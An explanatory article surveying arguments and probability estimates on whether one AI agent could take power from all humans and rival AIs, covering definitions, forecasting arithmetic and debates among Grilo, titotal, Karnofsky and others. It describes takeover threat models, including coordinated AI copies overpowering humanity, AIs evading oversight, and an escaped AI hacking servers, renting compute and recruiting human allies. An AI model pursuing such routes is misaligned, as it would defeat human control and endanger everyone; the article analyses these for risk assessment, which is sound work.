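# Could one superintelligent AI take power from all humans and all rival AIs? The arguments and the probability estimates

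## The claim, its terms and the events that the probabilities describe

A single-agent AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one artificial intelligence (AI) gains more power than all humans and all other AIs combined, and keeps it. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed the idea since at least the early 2000s. They disagree about whether it could happen, and their published probabilities differ greatly, partly because they are often for different events.

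Two of those numbers mark the range. Vasco Grilo, who writes about risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance that one AI agent will outweigh all other AIs and humans within ten years below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. He calls this a guess, though one he endorses. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of making AIs pursue the goals people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

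The figures differ by a factor of at least 10,000, but they are for different events. Grilo's event requires one AI to overpower all humans and all other AIs, but it doesn't require anyone to die. Hubinger's event is the death of every human, whether caused by one AI or many. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how this would happen. Both estimates could be right, because AIs might kill everyone without any one AI overpowering all the others.

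Grilo does reject extinction too, though. In an older exchange, in the comments under *The bullseye framework*, a forum post that argues against AI doom, he guessed the yearly probability of human extinction over the next ten years at around one in a million. That comes to about one in 100,000 for the decade, so Grilo and Hubinger remain roughly as far apart on extinction as their headline numbers suggest. (Elsewhere Grilo gave one in a million for the whole ten years, which widens the gap tenfold.)

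### What the terms mean

Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Grilo's estimate allows for the possibility of such an AI. When Erich Grunewald pressed him on this in the comments on *The bullseye framework*, Grilo answered that he was quite open to a single AI beating all humans at any task. He finds it extremely unlikely that an AI would be vastly better than all humans and all other AIs. He cares much more about relative capability, meaning how capable an agent is compared with the other agents around it, than about how it compares with people today.

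An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a similar definition from the International Organization for Standardization. Counting agents is harder than defining them. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or as eighteen.

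Their answer depends on the agents' goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins whom nobody can tell apart, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy so long as either of them gets what she wants, they will cover for each other, and the law has to treat them as one. Arbel and colleagues are concerned with legal liability, but their test applies fairly well to an AI takeover. A million copies of a model would count as one agent if they all worked for the same outcome and did not mind which of them held the power.

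AIs can also be counted in other ways. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews four units that the philosopher David Chalmers discusses: the model itself, a copy running on particular hardware, a "virtual" copy, and a thread, which is a chain of virtual copies that handle one conversation in turn. Counting by model gives a handful of leading AIs, while counting by thread gives millions. Chalmers is trying to identify minds, and a thread seems an odd unit for a takeover, which would have to outlast any conversation. But the choice of unit affects the probability, because someone who counts every copy separately can call single-agent takeover nearly impossible while fully expecting the copies of one model to take over the world together.

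Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose the ability to decide what happens to them, whether or not they survive. Policy documents more often use "loss of control", which covers far more. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, uses the phrase only for AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes that definition and points out that a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically also a loss-of-control event.

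In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop, and defined three bands. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control is great damage that they can contain only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is maximal and permanent harm, with extinction as the example. They left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Their scheme therefore has no clear place for a world in which humans live on under AI rule, the outcome that matters most for the question of takeover.

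That outcome could happen without a coup. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active loss of control, where AIs evade or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions to AIs because competitors are doing so or because they trust the AIs' judgement. If the handover became irreversible, humans would have lost power to AIs collectively, with no single AI in charge.

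In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination. This condition is more demanding than Grilo's. In an analysis of the US–China AI race for the group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" than an opponent is not enough to subjugate it, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These examples fit a hostile AI imperfectly, because Mateusz is asking whether a state can impose its values by means it finds morally acceptable, and an AI might not care whether its means are moral.

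Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the circumstances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also suggests that dominating the world may require much more than destroying it, because a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI that destroyed civilisation along with itself would not have dominated the world.

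Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a related term, "singleton", as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a friendly superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and it may contain any number of agents with their own goals. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but this is not a forecast of AI takeover, because the singleton could take any of these forms.

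### Which events contain which

Five events come up again and again in the estimates.

| Event | What has to happen | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incident | AI causes harm to people or property, on any scale | Includes every global catastrophe that AI causes |
| Global catastrophe | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a set period | Includes extinction, if the deaths fall within the period |
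| Disempowerment by AIs | Humans permanently lose power to AIs, however many there are | Includes single-agent takeover |
| Single-agent takeover | One AI agent outweighs all humans and all other AIs, and keeps its power | Always a case of disempowerment by AIs |
| Extinction | AI causes the death of every human | Overlaps with disempowerment by AIs |

A special case of an event cannot be more probable than the event itself, so a single-agent takeover cannot be more probable than disempowerment by AIs in general. The same rule applies to Grilo's upper bound, which is on the probability that an agent gains more power than everyone else combined, even if it loses that lead a year later. A lasting takeover is a special case of that event, so anyone who accepts Grilo's bound must also accept it for a lasting takeover.

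(An AI that outweighed everyone but reliably obeyed some group of people would be that group's instrument. That would be a human takeover, and it belongs in none of the last three rows unless it ends in extinction.)

Neither extinction nor disempowerment by AIs implies the other. If a terrorist used an AI to design a pathogen that killed everybody, humans would be extinct, but no AI would have taken power from them. AIs could also rule while humans lived on, perhaps comfortably. Freitas Groff (2023) gave this second outcome considerable weight. Starting from reference classes, sets of past cases whose frequency serves as a starting estimate for a new one, Freitas Groff estimated an expected degree of AI control over the world far above the probability of extinction. Freitas Groff described the exercise as rough and non-academic, and it is best read as a reason to keep the two numbers separate.

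For events that overlap, the probability that at least one happens is the sum of the two minus the probability of both:

P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment) − P(both)

"P(doom)" is an informal name for one's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean literal extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone who gives 12% to extinction, 20% to disempowerment and 8% to both together gives 24% to at least one of them. Asked for a p(doom), this person could honestly answer 12% or 24%, depending on the definition.

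### Converting between time horizons

A probability also needs a period. If the risk in each year is h, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h and through n years with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The chance that the event happens at some point in those n years is therefore

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If h is one in a million and n is ten, the result is almost exactly one in 100,000. This calculation converts Grilo's yearly figure for extinction into a figure for the decade, which happens to equal his bound on single-agent takeover, although the events differ. Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives nearly the same answer when the risk is this small, but gives too high an answer when the risk is large. For example, a 10% yearly risk adds up to about 65% over ten years, not 100%.

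In reverse, the formula converts a probability p over n years into a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n), so 10% a decade is about 1.05% a year. If that yearly risk stayed the same from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, the total risk would be about 54%. Someone who gives 25% for the same 74 years is implying less than 4% a decade, if the risk is spread evenly. Two people's estimates can therefore look closer together or further apart than they are when one covers a decade and the other the century.

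But the risk need not be the same every year, and hardly anyone in this field thinks it is. GDN Online reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and was worried about AI that might soon develop and improve itself. Treating his 10% as a constant yearly risk of 1.05% for ten years would misdescribe that view, since most of the risk would come in whichever years much stronger systems arrive. When the risk varies from year to year, the total risk is one minus the product of the yearly chances of getting through, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) and so on.

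Some published probabilities don't specify a time period. Semafor quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as calling a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". The quotation includes no date by which extinction would happen, so the estimate can't be converted into a yearly risk.

### Estimates with an "if"

Grilo's and Hubinger's figures are unconditional: they cover every way the next ten years might go, including futures in which nobody builds superintelligence. Many other estimates are conditional. They give the probability of a disaster if superintelligence arrives, or if AIs take over, or if governments do nothing. To get from a conditional estimate to an unconditional one, a forecaster also needs the probability of the condition:

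P(takeover) = P(superintelligence) × P(takeover if superintelligence) + P(no superintelligence) × P(takeover if none)

Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and takeover a 20% chance if it arrives and a negligible chance otherwise, puts the overall probability of takeover at 10%. Someone who agrees on the 20% but gives superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving in that time gets 1%. They disagree only about timing, but a reader couldn't tell that from the final numbers. A very small unconditional probability may also reflect either doubt that superintelligence will arrive or confidence that people and other AIs would contain it.

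In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses what would happen if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. Greenblatt's guess is that about 50% of people now alive would die in expectation (the average over the possible outcomes) and that literal extinction within 300 years would be about 25% likely. These figures are well below 100% because keeping humans alive would take a minute fraction of the AIs' resources, so even a slight preference for doing so might be enough. One commenter objected that the chance of AIs caring even a little was no more than 10–15%, which would raise the extinction figure a lot.

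If extinction follows takeover only a quarter of the time, and takeover is the only route to it, then Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction requires a 40% chance of takeover. The required chance is in fact higher, because Greenblatt counts extinction within three centuries and Hubinger within one decade. If the chance of extinction given takeover were 80%, a 12.5% chance of takeover would be enough. Hubinger did not say how likely he thinks extinction is after a takeover. Greenblatt's takeover is also by "AIs" in the plural, so even a firm probability of it would only be an upper limit on the probability that one agent takes everything.

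### The four points in dispute

People who put the probability of single-agent takeover near zero and people who consider it a real possibility disagree on four questions. The first is whether one AI could be better than every specialist, human or artificial, at everything a takeover would require. The second is whether one AI could pull far enough ahead of its rivals before they caught up, most plausibly through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The third is whether the other AIs would resist a would-be ruler, stand aside or join it. The fourth is whether an AI that out-thinks everyone could also get control of the factories, weapons and power supplies that people currently run.

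## The case that one agent taking all power is wildly improbable

Grilo's bound of 0.001% doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, because if all AIs improve together, any would-be ruler faces stronger opponents too. He made the argument piecemeal, in forum comments. In order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Whether an agent can take over depends mostly on its capability relative to other agents, human and artificial.
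2. To come out on top, it would have to be close to the best at everything a takeover requires, including strategy, persuasion, cybersecurity and engineering.
3. Specialists beat generalists, so different agents will be best at different things.
4. So no single agent will be close to the best at all of them.
5. So no single agent will take over the world.

Grilo wrote under *The bullseye framework* that the argument could fail in theory, if one group of agents improved so much in a short time that it could take control of the world. He thinks this is very unlikely in practice, but he didn't explain why there, and anyone who expects an intelligence explosion will want a reason.

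The computational physicist who wrote the post under the name titotal illustrates step 3 with triathletes. Olympic triathletes usually aren't champion swimmers, cyclists or runners, because they have to split their training three ways. A relay team of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner would beat the best triathlete. The analogy doesn't establish that AIs face the same trade-off, and much of the argument depends on whether they do.

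### The exchange with Grunewald

Grilo's exchange with Erich Grunewald began with a different claim, from titotal's *The bullseye framework*, that an AI would be especially bad at things nobody built it to do, such as conquering the planet. Grunewald replied that companies would train AIs in most of the relevant skills anyway, and listed eight: strategic planning, getting people to do what it wants, controlling physical systems, cybersecurity, researching new technologies, engineering, running large organisations, and communicating with humans and other AIs. On this view, taking control of humanity is much more like running a multinational than playing chess.

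Grilo answered that humans train in all of those skills too, but no single human specialises in all of them. Grunewald agreed that a conqueror would have to be close to the best in all of them, but didn't see why that was so unlikely for an AI. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models, performance rose on almost everything at once, whereas a person usually gets better at one or two things in a year. Grilo replied that a child also gets better at everything between ten and twenty, yet adults still specialise. He added that people with higher IQs tend to do better at all sorts of tasks, but the chance of finding one person who outperforms 99.9% of workers in every one of those areas is "astronomically low".

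How low the probability is depends on how correlated the skills are. If all eight were independent, a given person's chance of being in the top 0.1% at every one would be (1/1,000)⁸, or 10⁻²⁴, and almost certainly nobody among eight billion people would qualify. If they were perfectly correlated, anyone in the top 0.1% at one would be in the top 0.1% at all, and eight million people would qualify. Humans fall somewhere in between, and nobody has time to pursue eight careers. Grunewald's point about GPT-4 is, in effect, that AI skills are much closer to the perfectly correlated case.

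But even perfect correlation wouldn't produce a takeover. An agent that outperforms 99.9% of workers is still matched or beaten by one in a thousand, and if some of those are rival AIs, it may have no lead. When Grunewald asked, Grilo confirmed that he doubted one AI would have a lead over the others, but agreed that even unspecialised AIs might eventually surpass the best human specialists. Grunewald found it at least plausible that no AI would outclass all the others.

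The two ended up closer to agreement than they started, and Grilo conceded a lot. Someone can accept all five steps and still expect humans to lose power to AIs as a group.

No one in the exchange challenged step 2, which is probably the weakest of the five. Rulers have rarely been their country's best general, engineer and economist, and have relied on other people for those skills. An AI that was mediocre at engineering could hire, copy or command a better system, and a big enough lead in one decisive area, such as weapons, might make up for weaknesses elsewhere. Grilo could reply that the specialists would have no reason to work for a usurper. That may well be right, but the argument would then depend on how the other AIs would behave, not just on the gains from specialisation.

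### Half of the world's listed companies

Grilo gave his 0.001% figure on 30 January 2026, in the comments under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by the founders of the AI company Mechanize. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, had written that even a human who became superintelligent would pose a high risk of disaster. Grilo said he would worry about a single human with much more power than all other humans combined, or an AI agent with more power than all other AIs and humans. But he put the probability of either arising in the next ten years below 0.001%. On 6 February, he repeated the bound for one human or AI dominating all others.

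To show how far the world is from that, he took Elon Musk's net worth of $765 billion and divided it by the value of all publicly listed companies, $141 trillion:

765 billion ÷ 141 trillion ≈ 0.54%

The largest private fortune would have to grow about 92-fold relative to the world's stock markets to reach half of their total value. Over ten years, it would have to outgrow them by about 57% a year. This comparison is sobering even if such growth isn't strictly impossible.

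Whether wealth is a fair stand-in for power is another matter. In some ways the 0.54% flatters Musk. Listed companies are only part of what people own, and they leave out houses, land and everything that belongs to governments. A fortune is also only worth something while courts and governments honour it, and a state can freeze or tax it. But money can buy influence out of proportion to its share. Guy Raveh replied to Grilo that Musk had already used his wealth to fund Donald Trump's campaign and so got to close down USAID, the American aid agency, which Raveh thought could kill millions. (Grilo answered that Musk was not the only person responsible for the aid cuts.)

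Katz preferred to define power as the ability to change the world according to one's preferences. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes "power to", the ability to bring things about, from "power over", the ability to control what others do. Wealth is mostly "power to". A takeover also needs "power over", which an AI that had seized the world's weapons would have even if it owned no shares.

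Another of Grilo's own numbers shows more clearly that a small share of resources can be enough to dominate. Katz had compared AI to early humans, who were cleverer than other species for a long time without dominating them, until one jump in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* "wreak havoc across the globe". Grilo wasn't sure that humans are more powerful than all other organisms together, and calculated that they use 19.6 terawatts, about 0.7% of the power that all living things use. That is not much more than Musk's share of the stock market, yet humans largely control the planet with it. Katz noted that people depend on other organisms, but those organisms can't exploit the dependency.

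Grilo replied that this wrongly treats humans as one coordinated group. If all 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth acted together, he said, they would arguably have more power than humans do. His reply is fair, but it also means that a small share can be enough when everyone else is badly coordinated, so a low share alone can't show that an agent is harmless. We can't infer from Musk's wealth how well a million copies of one AI model would coordinate, and they might do so far better than any million people.

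Katz also thought it "pretty wild" to be so confident about a field that changes this fast. Grilo responded that a low estimate can go with great uncertainty. An event whose probability could be anywhere between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ is still extremely unlikely. But that is true only if the whole range is low. If Grilo gave a 1% chance to his picture of the world being wrong, and a 1% chance to single-agent takeover in that case, his overall estimate would be at least 0.01%, ten times his upper bound. To keep the bound, he has to be very sure of the argument itself, and a sensible person could doubt at least two of its steps.

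### From mammals to one in ten million

For human extinction, Grilo starts from the fossil record. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of one in a million a year, or one in 100,000 a decade. He adjusts this downwards because mammals usually die out from competition with other species or changes in the climate, and he thinks both are far less likely to wipe out humans, who live all over the globe. In one thread he cut the yearly figure by a factor of ten because humans currently have tight control of AI development.

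His results differ from thread to thread:

| Event | Period | Grilo's probability | Where he gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent outweighs all others | Next ten years | Below 1 in 100,000 | Comments on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, January and February 2026 |
| Human extinction | Each of the next ten years | About 1 in a million | Exchange with Grunewald |
| Human extinction | Each year | About 1 in 10 million | Discussion of a bet running to the end of 2027 |
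| Human extinction | 2025 to 2034 | Below 1 in a million | Discussion of where to donate |
| Human extinction | Next ten years | About 1 in 10 million | Comment on a post giving AI a 1–2% chance of killing everyone |

Converted to probabilities per decade, the extinction figures range from one in 100,000 to one in ten million, a hundredfold difference. Grilo calls most of them guesses, and they are best read as rough expressions of the view that the risk is negligible.

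In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) announced a €10,000 bet that AI would not kill everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a human can, was zero to five years away, and that doom was about 90% likely once it arrived. In the discussion, Grilo gave a 0.1% chance to the world economy growing by at least 30% in a single year by 2027, and a 0.01% chance to extinction if it did. These multiply to one in ten million, but he chose them to be consistent with that number, so they don't support it independently.

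Colbourn objected to the comparison with mammals because there was no significant technology for 99.99% of the last million years. To Colbourn, the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out its less intelligent relatives seemed a more relevant precedent. This objection is hard to answer. Competition from another species is a common cause of mammal extinctions, and a population of superintelligent AIs would be the closest thing to a new competitor that humans have ever faced. The average lifespan of a mammal species can't settle how dangerous that competitor would be, and it has no bearing on whether one AI could overpower the rest.

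Grilo's second argument about extinction uses data on wars. When researchers fit a power law (a curve on which each tenfold increase in size cuts the frequency by the same factor) to the number of battle deaths per war, the average exponent is about 1.6. A death toll ten times as large is then 10⁻¹·⁶, or about 2.5%, as likely. Another forum writer had estimated a 20% chance that superintelligence would arrive within ten years and a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within the decade. Under the power law, a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity should be about 40 times as likely as one that kills everybody, which would give it a probability of 239%. No probability can exceed 100%, so Grilo concluded that something was wrong with the 6% estimate.

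The other writer liked the model but thought it didn't apply, because superintelligent AI would either kill everyone or kill no one. The writer considered an AI catastrophe that killed only 10% of humanity much less likely than extinction. That reply is consistent, because the chance of losing at least 10% of humanity then only has to be a little above the 6% chance of extinction. The calculation shows that an AI takeover can't both resemble a war and have a 6% chance of killing everyone, but people who expect extinction never thought it would resemble a war. The writer added that even someone 99% sure of the power law should get most of their extinction estimate from the 1% chance that it's wrong.

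Grilo says he is open to a much higher figure but wants stronger evidence first, such as an AI catastrophe that kills a million people in one year, or a quantitative model with inputs based on data. That demand is reasonable for someone who expects disasters to grow gradually, but someone who expects the first serious takeover attempt to succeed would expect the evidence to come too late.

### Four kinds of AI

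Grilo's argument is about whether one agent could outclass the others. *The bullseye framework* also considers intent, sorting AIs into four groups by whether they want to kill or enslave all humans and whether they could.

| | Not hostile | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Not capable of world conquest** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Capable of world conquest** | "Friendly superman" | Human extinction or enslavement |

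A flawed tool may hurt people by accident or through misuse. A "warning shot" is an AI that attacks and loses. Only an AI that is both hostile and capable would end human rule, and titotal doesn't believe any AI will ever be both. The four outcomes needn't be equally likely, and hostility and capability needn't be independent. A weak AI might have no wish to take over because it can tell that it would fail.

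The usual argument for doom is that most possible AIs would want something incompatible with human survival. titotal replies that most possible AIs would also be incapable of conquering the world. The eight billion people alive today are general intelligences, and none of them can do it. Humans hold the resources, can fight without computers or electricity, and can inspect or delete an AI until it openly rebels.

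The AI's own likely flaws are another reason to doubt that it could take all power. All complex software has bugs and all animals have mental flaws, so we should expect AGI to have flaws too, unless someone shows otherwise. Training removes only the flaws that hurt performance on the task. Bobby Fischer, for example, believed conspiracy theories that never made him worse at chess. An AI could try to correct itself, but it would use the same flawed judgement, like someone certain that the Earth is flat who explains away each new piece of evidence.

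The other reason is that some problems can't be solved by thought alone. Solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, exactly for even a few atoms would need more memory than there are atoms in the universe, so physicists use approximations and check them by experiment. If a takeover plan involves steps like that, the AI has to experiment too, and experiments take time, sometimes fail and can expose the AI. This argument seems stronger than the one about bugs because, judging by Grunewald's list of skills, ordinary commercial training would remove many of the flaws that matter.

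### Learning from failed attempts

If most hostile AIs are too weak to win, the first ones to try will lose. titotal thinks some will try early, because an AI that waits risks being overtaken by a stronger AI with different goals. Each failure makes the next attempt harder, because people watch AIs more closely and block the route the last one used. It also leads them to spend more on safety research, which makes the next AI less likely to be hostile.

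In the post's illustrative story, each AI starts with a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to take over. Some rebel and fail. In the next generation, the chance of friendliness rises to one in a thousand, but the chance of being able to take over stays at one in a billion because extra monitoring offsets the extra computing power. After another round, the chance of friendliness reaches 50%, and from then on people can use safe AIs to build and guard the others.

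titotal's story works only if there aren't too many AIs. If each AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to take over, a million independent AIs give about a 0.1% chance that at least one could, and a billion give about 63%. If a billion copies of the same model all have the same abilities, they count as one chance instead of a billion, which helps titotal's case a great deal. But the one-in-a-billion figure is invented, and so is the assumption that it stays constant as the AIs get stronger.

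One commenter objected that sceptics describe one AI that fails and think they have refuted the whole scenario. If an AI doesn't destroy the world, the commenter argued, "people will build a more capable one", and so on until one succeeds.

In reply, titotal argued that earlier events affect the final outcome. If a rogue AI killed ten million people before anyone stopped it, the world that built the next AI would have different laws, better security and far more people working on the problem. If the difficulty of a takeover rises faster than AI capability, a stronger AI can be further from success than a weaker one was. Humanity might also ban AI and enforce the ban, or many equally strong safe AIs might be ready to stop each new rogue AI.

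This answers the objection as stated. More capable AIs don't lead to takeover if defences improve faster, and the commenter gave no reason to doubt that they would, though titotal also gave little reason to expect it. The argument depends on people having enough time to learn from one attempt before the next, and regulation takes years, so a warning shot is less useful when there is less time. When writing the post, in the days of GPT-4, titotal suspected that AGI was at least decades away.

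The AIs that strike early and lose are also likely to be the weak or reckless ones, so people would learn most about the plans least likely to work. Another commenter doubted that early rebellions would teach people much. If an AI gambles on a 10% chance of winning because it expects stronger AIs soon, the commenter argued, humanity is doomed if those AIs are hostile and fine if they are friendly, with or without a warning. But the stronger AIs could be hostile and still too weak to win, and then a warning might be what allows people to defeat them.

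Seth Herd, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The bullseye framework*, thought titotal had argued successfully for longer timelines and a lower p(doom), but had given no scenario in which humanity survives in the long term. That's a little unfair, since the post gives two. In the happier one, a manager program assigns tasks to thousands of specialised AIs and never starts scheming because "for some reason" its architecture doesn't lend itself to it. The post doesn't explain what that reason is, so Herd's complaint does apply to that part of the scenario.

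### Other routes to a very low number

The philosopher David Thorstad put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. This was the lowest estimate from any named reviewer in Carlsmith (2021), *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which collects outside reviews of Carlsmith's own report. Thorstad gave a 75% chance that the relevant kind of AI would be feasible by then, so his low estimate did not come from expecting slow progress. Most of the reduction came from two other steps. He gave 0.1% to the claim that AIs that don't seek power would be much harder to build than AIs that do but are still attractive to deploy, and 0.5% to AIs' failures growing into the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

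Thorstad doubts that an AI would have the motive to take over, as well as the ability. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals, such as getting money or power, are useful for almost any final goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for AI takeover needs a strong version of this idea, and that none of its leading defences establishes one. The weak version is hard to deny, because people do like money. But as titotal replied when a commenter raised this, wanting money for food doesn't make anyone try to accumulate all the wealth on the planet. An AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might have a reason to conquer the world, but an AI that wants to do a reasonably good job of making them in a practical amount of time has no reason to.

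An anonymous academic computer scientist among Carlsmith's reviewers also gave an estimate under 0.001% by 2070, though a note beside the figures says this reviewer may have misread one of the questions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, shared some of Grilo's and titotal's reasons. He expected many competing AIs, and thought people could correct failures fairly easily unless AI improved explosively or many systems jointly deceived them for a long time. Yet his estimate was 0.5%, 500 times Grilo's bound. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Aschenbrenner's estimate covered a longer period and an event that didn't require a single winner. Still, the belief that rival AIs and human correction would probably prevent a catastrophe doesn't by itself imply an estimate as low as one in 100,000.

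The forum user fergusq bases a low estimate on timing. In a January 2026 reply to *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, fergusq argued that any particular decade is very unlikely to be the one in which humanity develops superintelligence, so a reasonable starting point is that it won't come soon. But this decade isn't a random one, because some of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence. This argument is also the most vulnerable to new developments, since each jump in AI capability counts directly against it. Grilo's argument would still hold if superintelligence arrived, as long as several rivals arrived at about the same time.

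## The case that AI could become capable enough to do it

An AI no cleverer than a good engineer could be dangerous if there were a hundred million copies of it. People who take the idea of a takeover seriously disagree about which of an AI's advantages over people matters most, but they usually point to some mix of better thinking, faster thinking, numbers, shared knowledge and tight coordination. Several of these have little to do with brilliance, and each makes the others more powerful.

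### Advantages over people

Better thinking can beat greater numbers, at least in some settings. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played a game against "the world". Four very strong players suggested moves, tens of thousands of people analysed and voted on them, and Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cite the game to show that a gain in ability can be worth a vast number of extra people, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on how AI could speed up technology. The game is weak evidence about takeovers, because the world had to play one move at a time on one board, while armies, governments and power companies can all act at once.

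An AI could also have an advantage in speed. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while computer chips switch billions of times a second. A single thought may take an AI far more steps, so it wouldn't be a million times faster, but the gap leaves room for it to think much faster than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They are writing about the pace of technology, but a government facing an opponent that thought ten times as fast would be in much the same position. Speed helps less when the AI has to wait for a drug trial or a delivery.

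Then there are the copies. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate an engineer, whereas a developer can copy an AI as fast as it can find hardware to run it on. Each copy starts with everything the original knew. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that people discovered only five years ago, and every later copy would have that training too. (What a copy learns on the job is different. It reaches the others only if the copy passes it on or the developer trains the model on it.)

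The philosopher Leonard Dung adds that AIs don't tire and can communicate constantly and almost instantly. If copies of one model also shared a goal, they wouldn't need to bargain over pay or guard against betraying each other. But they would probably share blind spots, so a trick that fooled one might fool them all.

A rival AI would also have all of these advantages over people, so they support the claim that AIs together could overpower humanity. The claim that a single agent could do so also requires either that the copies of one model count as one agent or that one AI gets far ahead of the rest, for example through an intelligence explosion.

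### Karnofsky's calculation

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers, by which he means they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He argues that they could do this without the "cognitive superpowers" Bostrom describes, which would let an AI do its own AI research, hack software everywhere, manipulate people, get rich quickly, plan without detection and design cheap weapons that overpower armies. Karnofsky thinks many readers will find Bostrom's picture convincing too.

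Suppose an AI can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training it, meaning creating it in the first place, takes far more computation than running it afterwards. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, on the assumption that such an AI arrives around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation that went into training could therefore run one copy for

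10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

or, more usefully, about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with existing groups of people. It is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If anything, the comparison understates the AIs' labour. A copy that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, against perhaps 2,000 for a person with a full-time job, so 317 million copies would do the work of about 1.4 billion people.

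The number of copies that could run at first depends heavily on how much computation training takes. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4. If human-level AI took only that much computation to train, and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run, the computation used for training would run fewer than 7,000 copies for a year. Dung, drawing on other estimates, expects enough computing power for hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. Human-level AI would therefore probably start with fewer copies if it arrived sooner.

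Karnofsky expects the AI copies to earn money, rent more hardware with it and find ways to run more copies on the same machines, which could soon bring their number into the billions. Each might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, programmer or trader. He agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he doubts that this would stop a large population of them for long. Whether he is right depends on how AIs could get physical power, which is a separate dispute.

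Karnofsky's argument depends on a large assumption, that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He says openly that he is setting motives aside, and this is a fair way to isolate the question of capability. But the assumption also removes Grilo's main obstacle, because AIs that all coordinate have no rivals among themselves. Karnofsky considers the objection that a balance of power between AIs would protect people, and answers that it wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to work together against humans. He writes that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. His argument is therefore about whether AIs in general could disempower humans, rather than whether a single AI could.

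He comes closest to describing a single-agent takeover in an appendix, where people are cautious and run very few human-level AIs. Much of the world's computing power would then be available to any AI that escaped, which the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, and use the money it made to rent more servers, with little competition for them. Limiting the use of AI as a precaution could therefore make it easier for one agent to win. But the scenario requires people to leave most of their computers free of powerful AI, and so far they have done the opposite.

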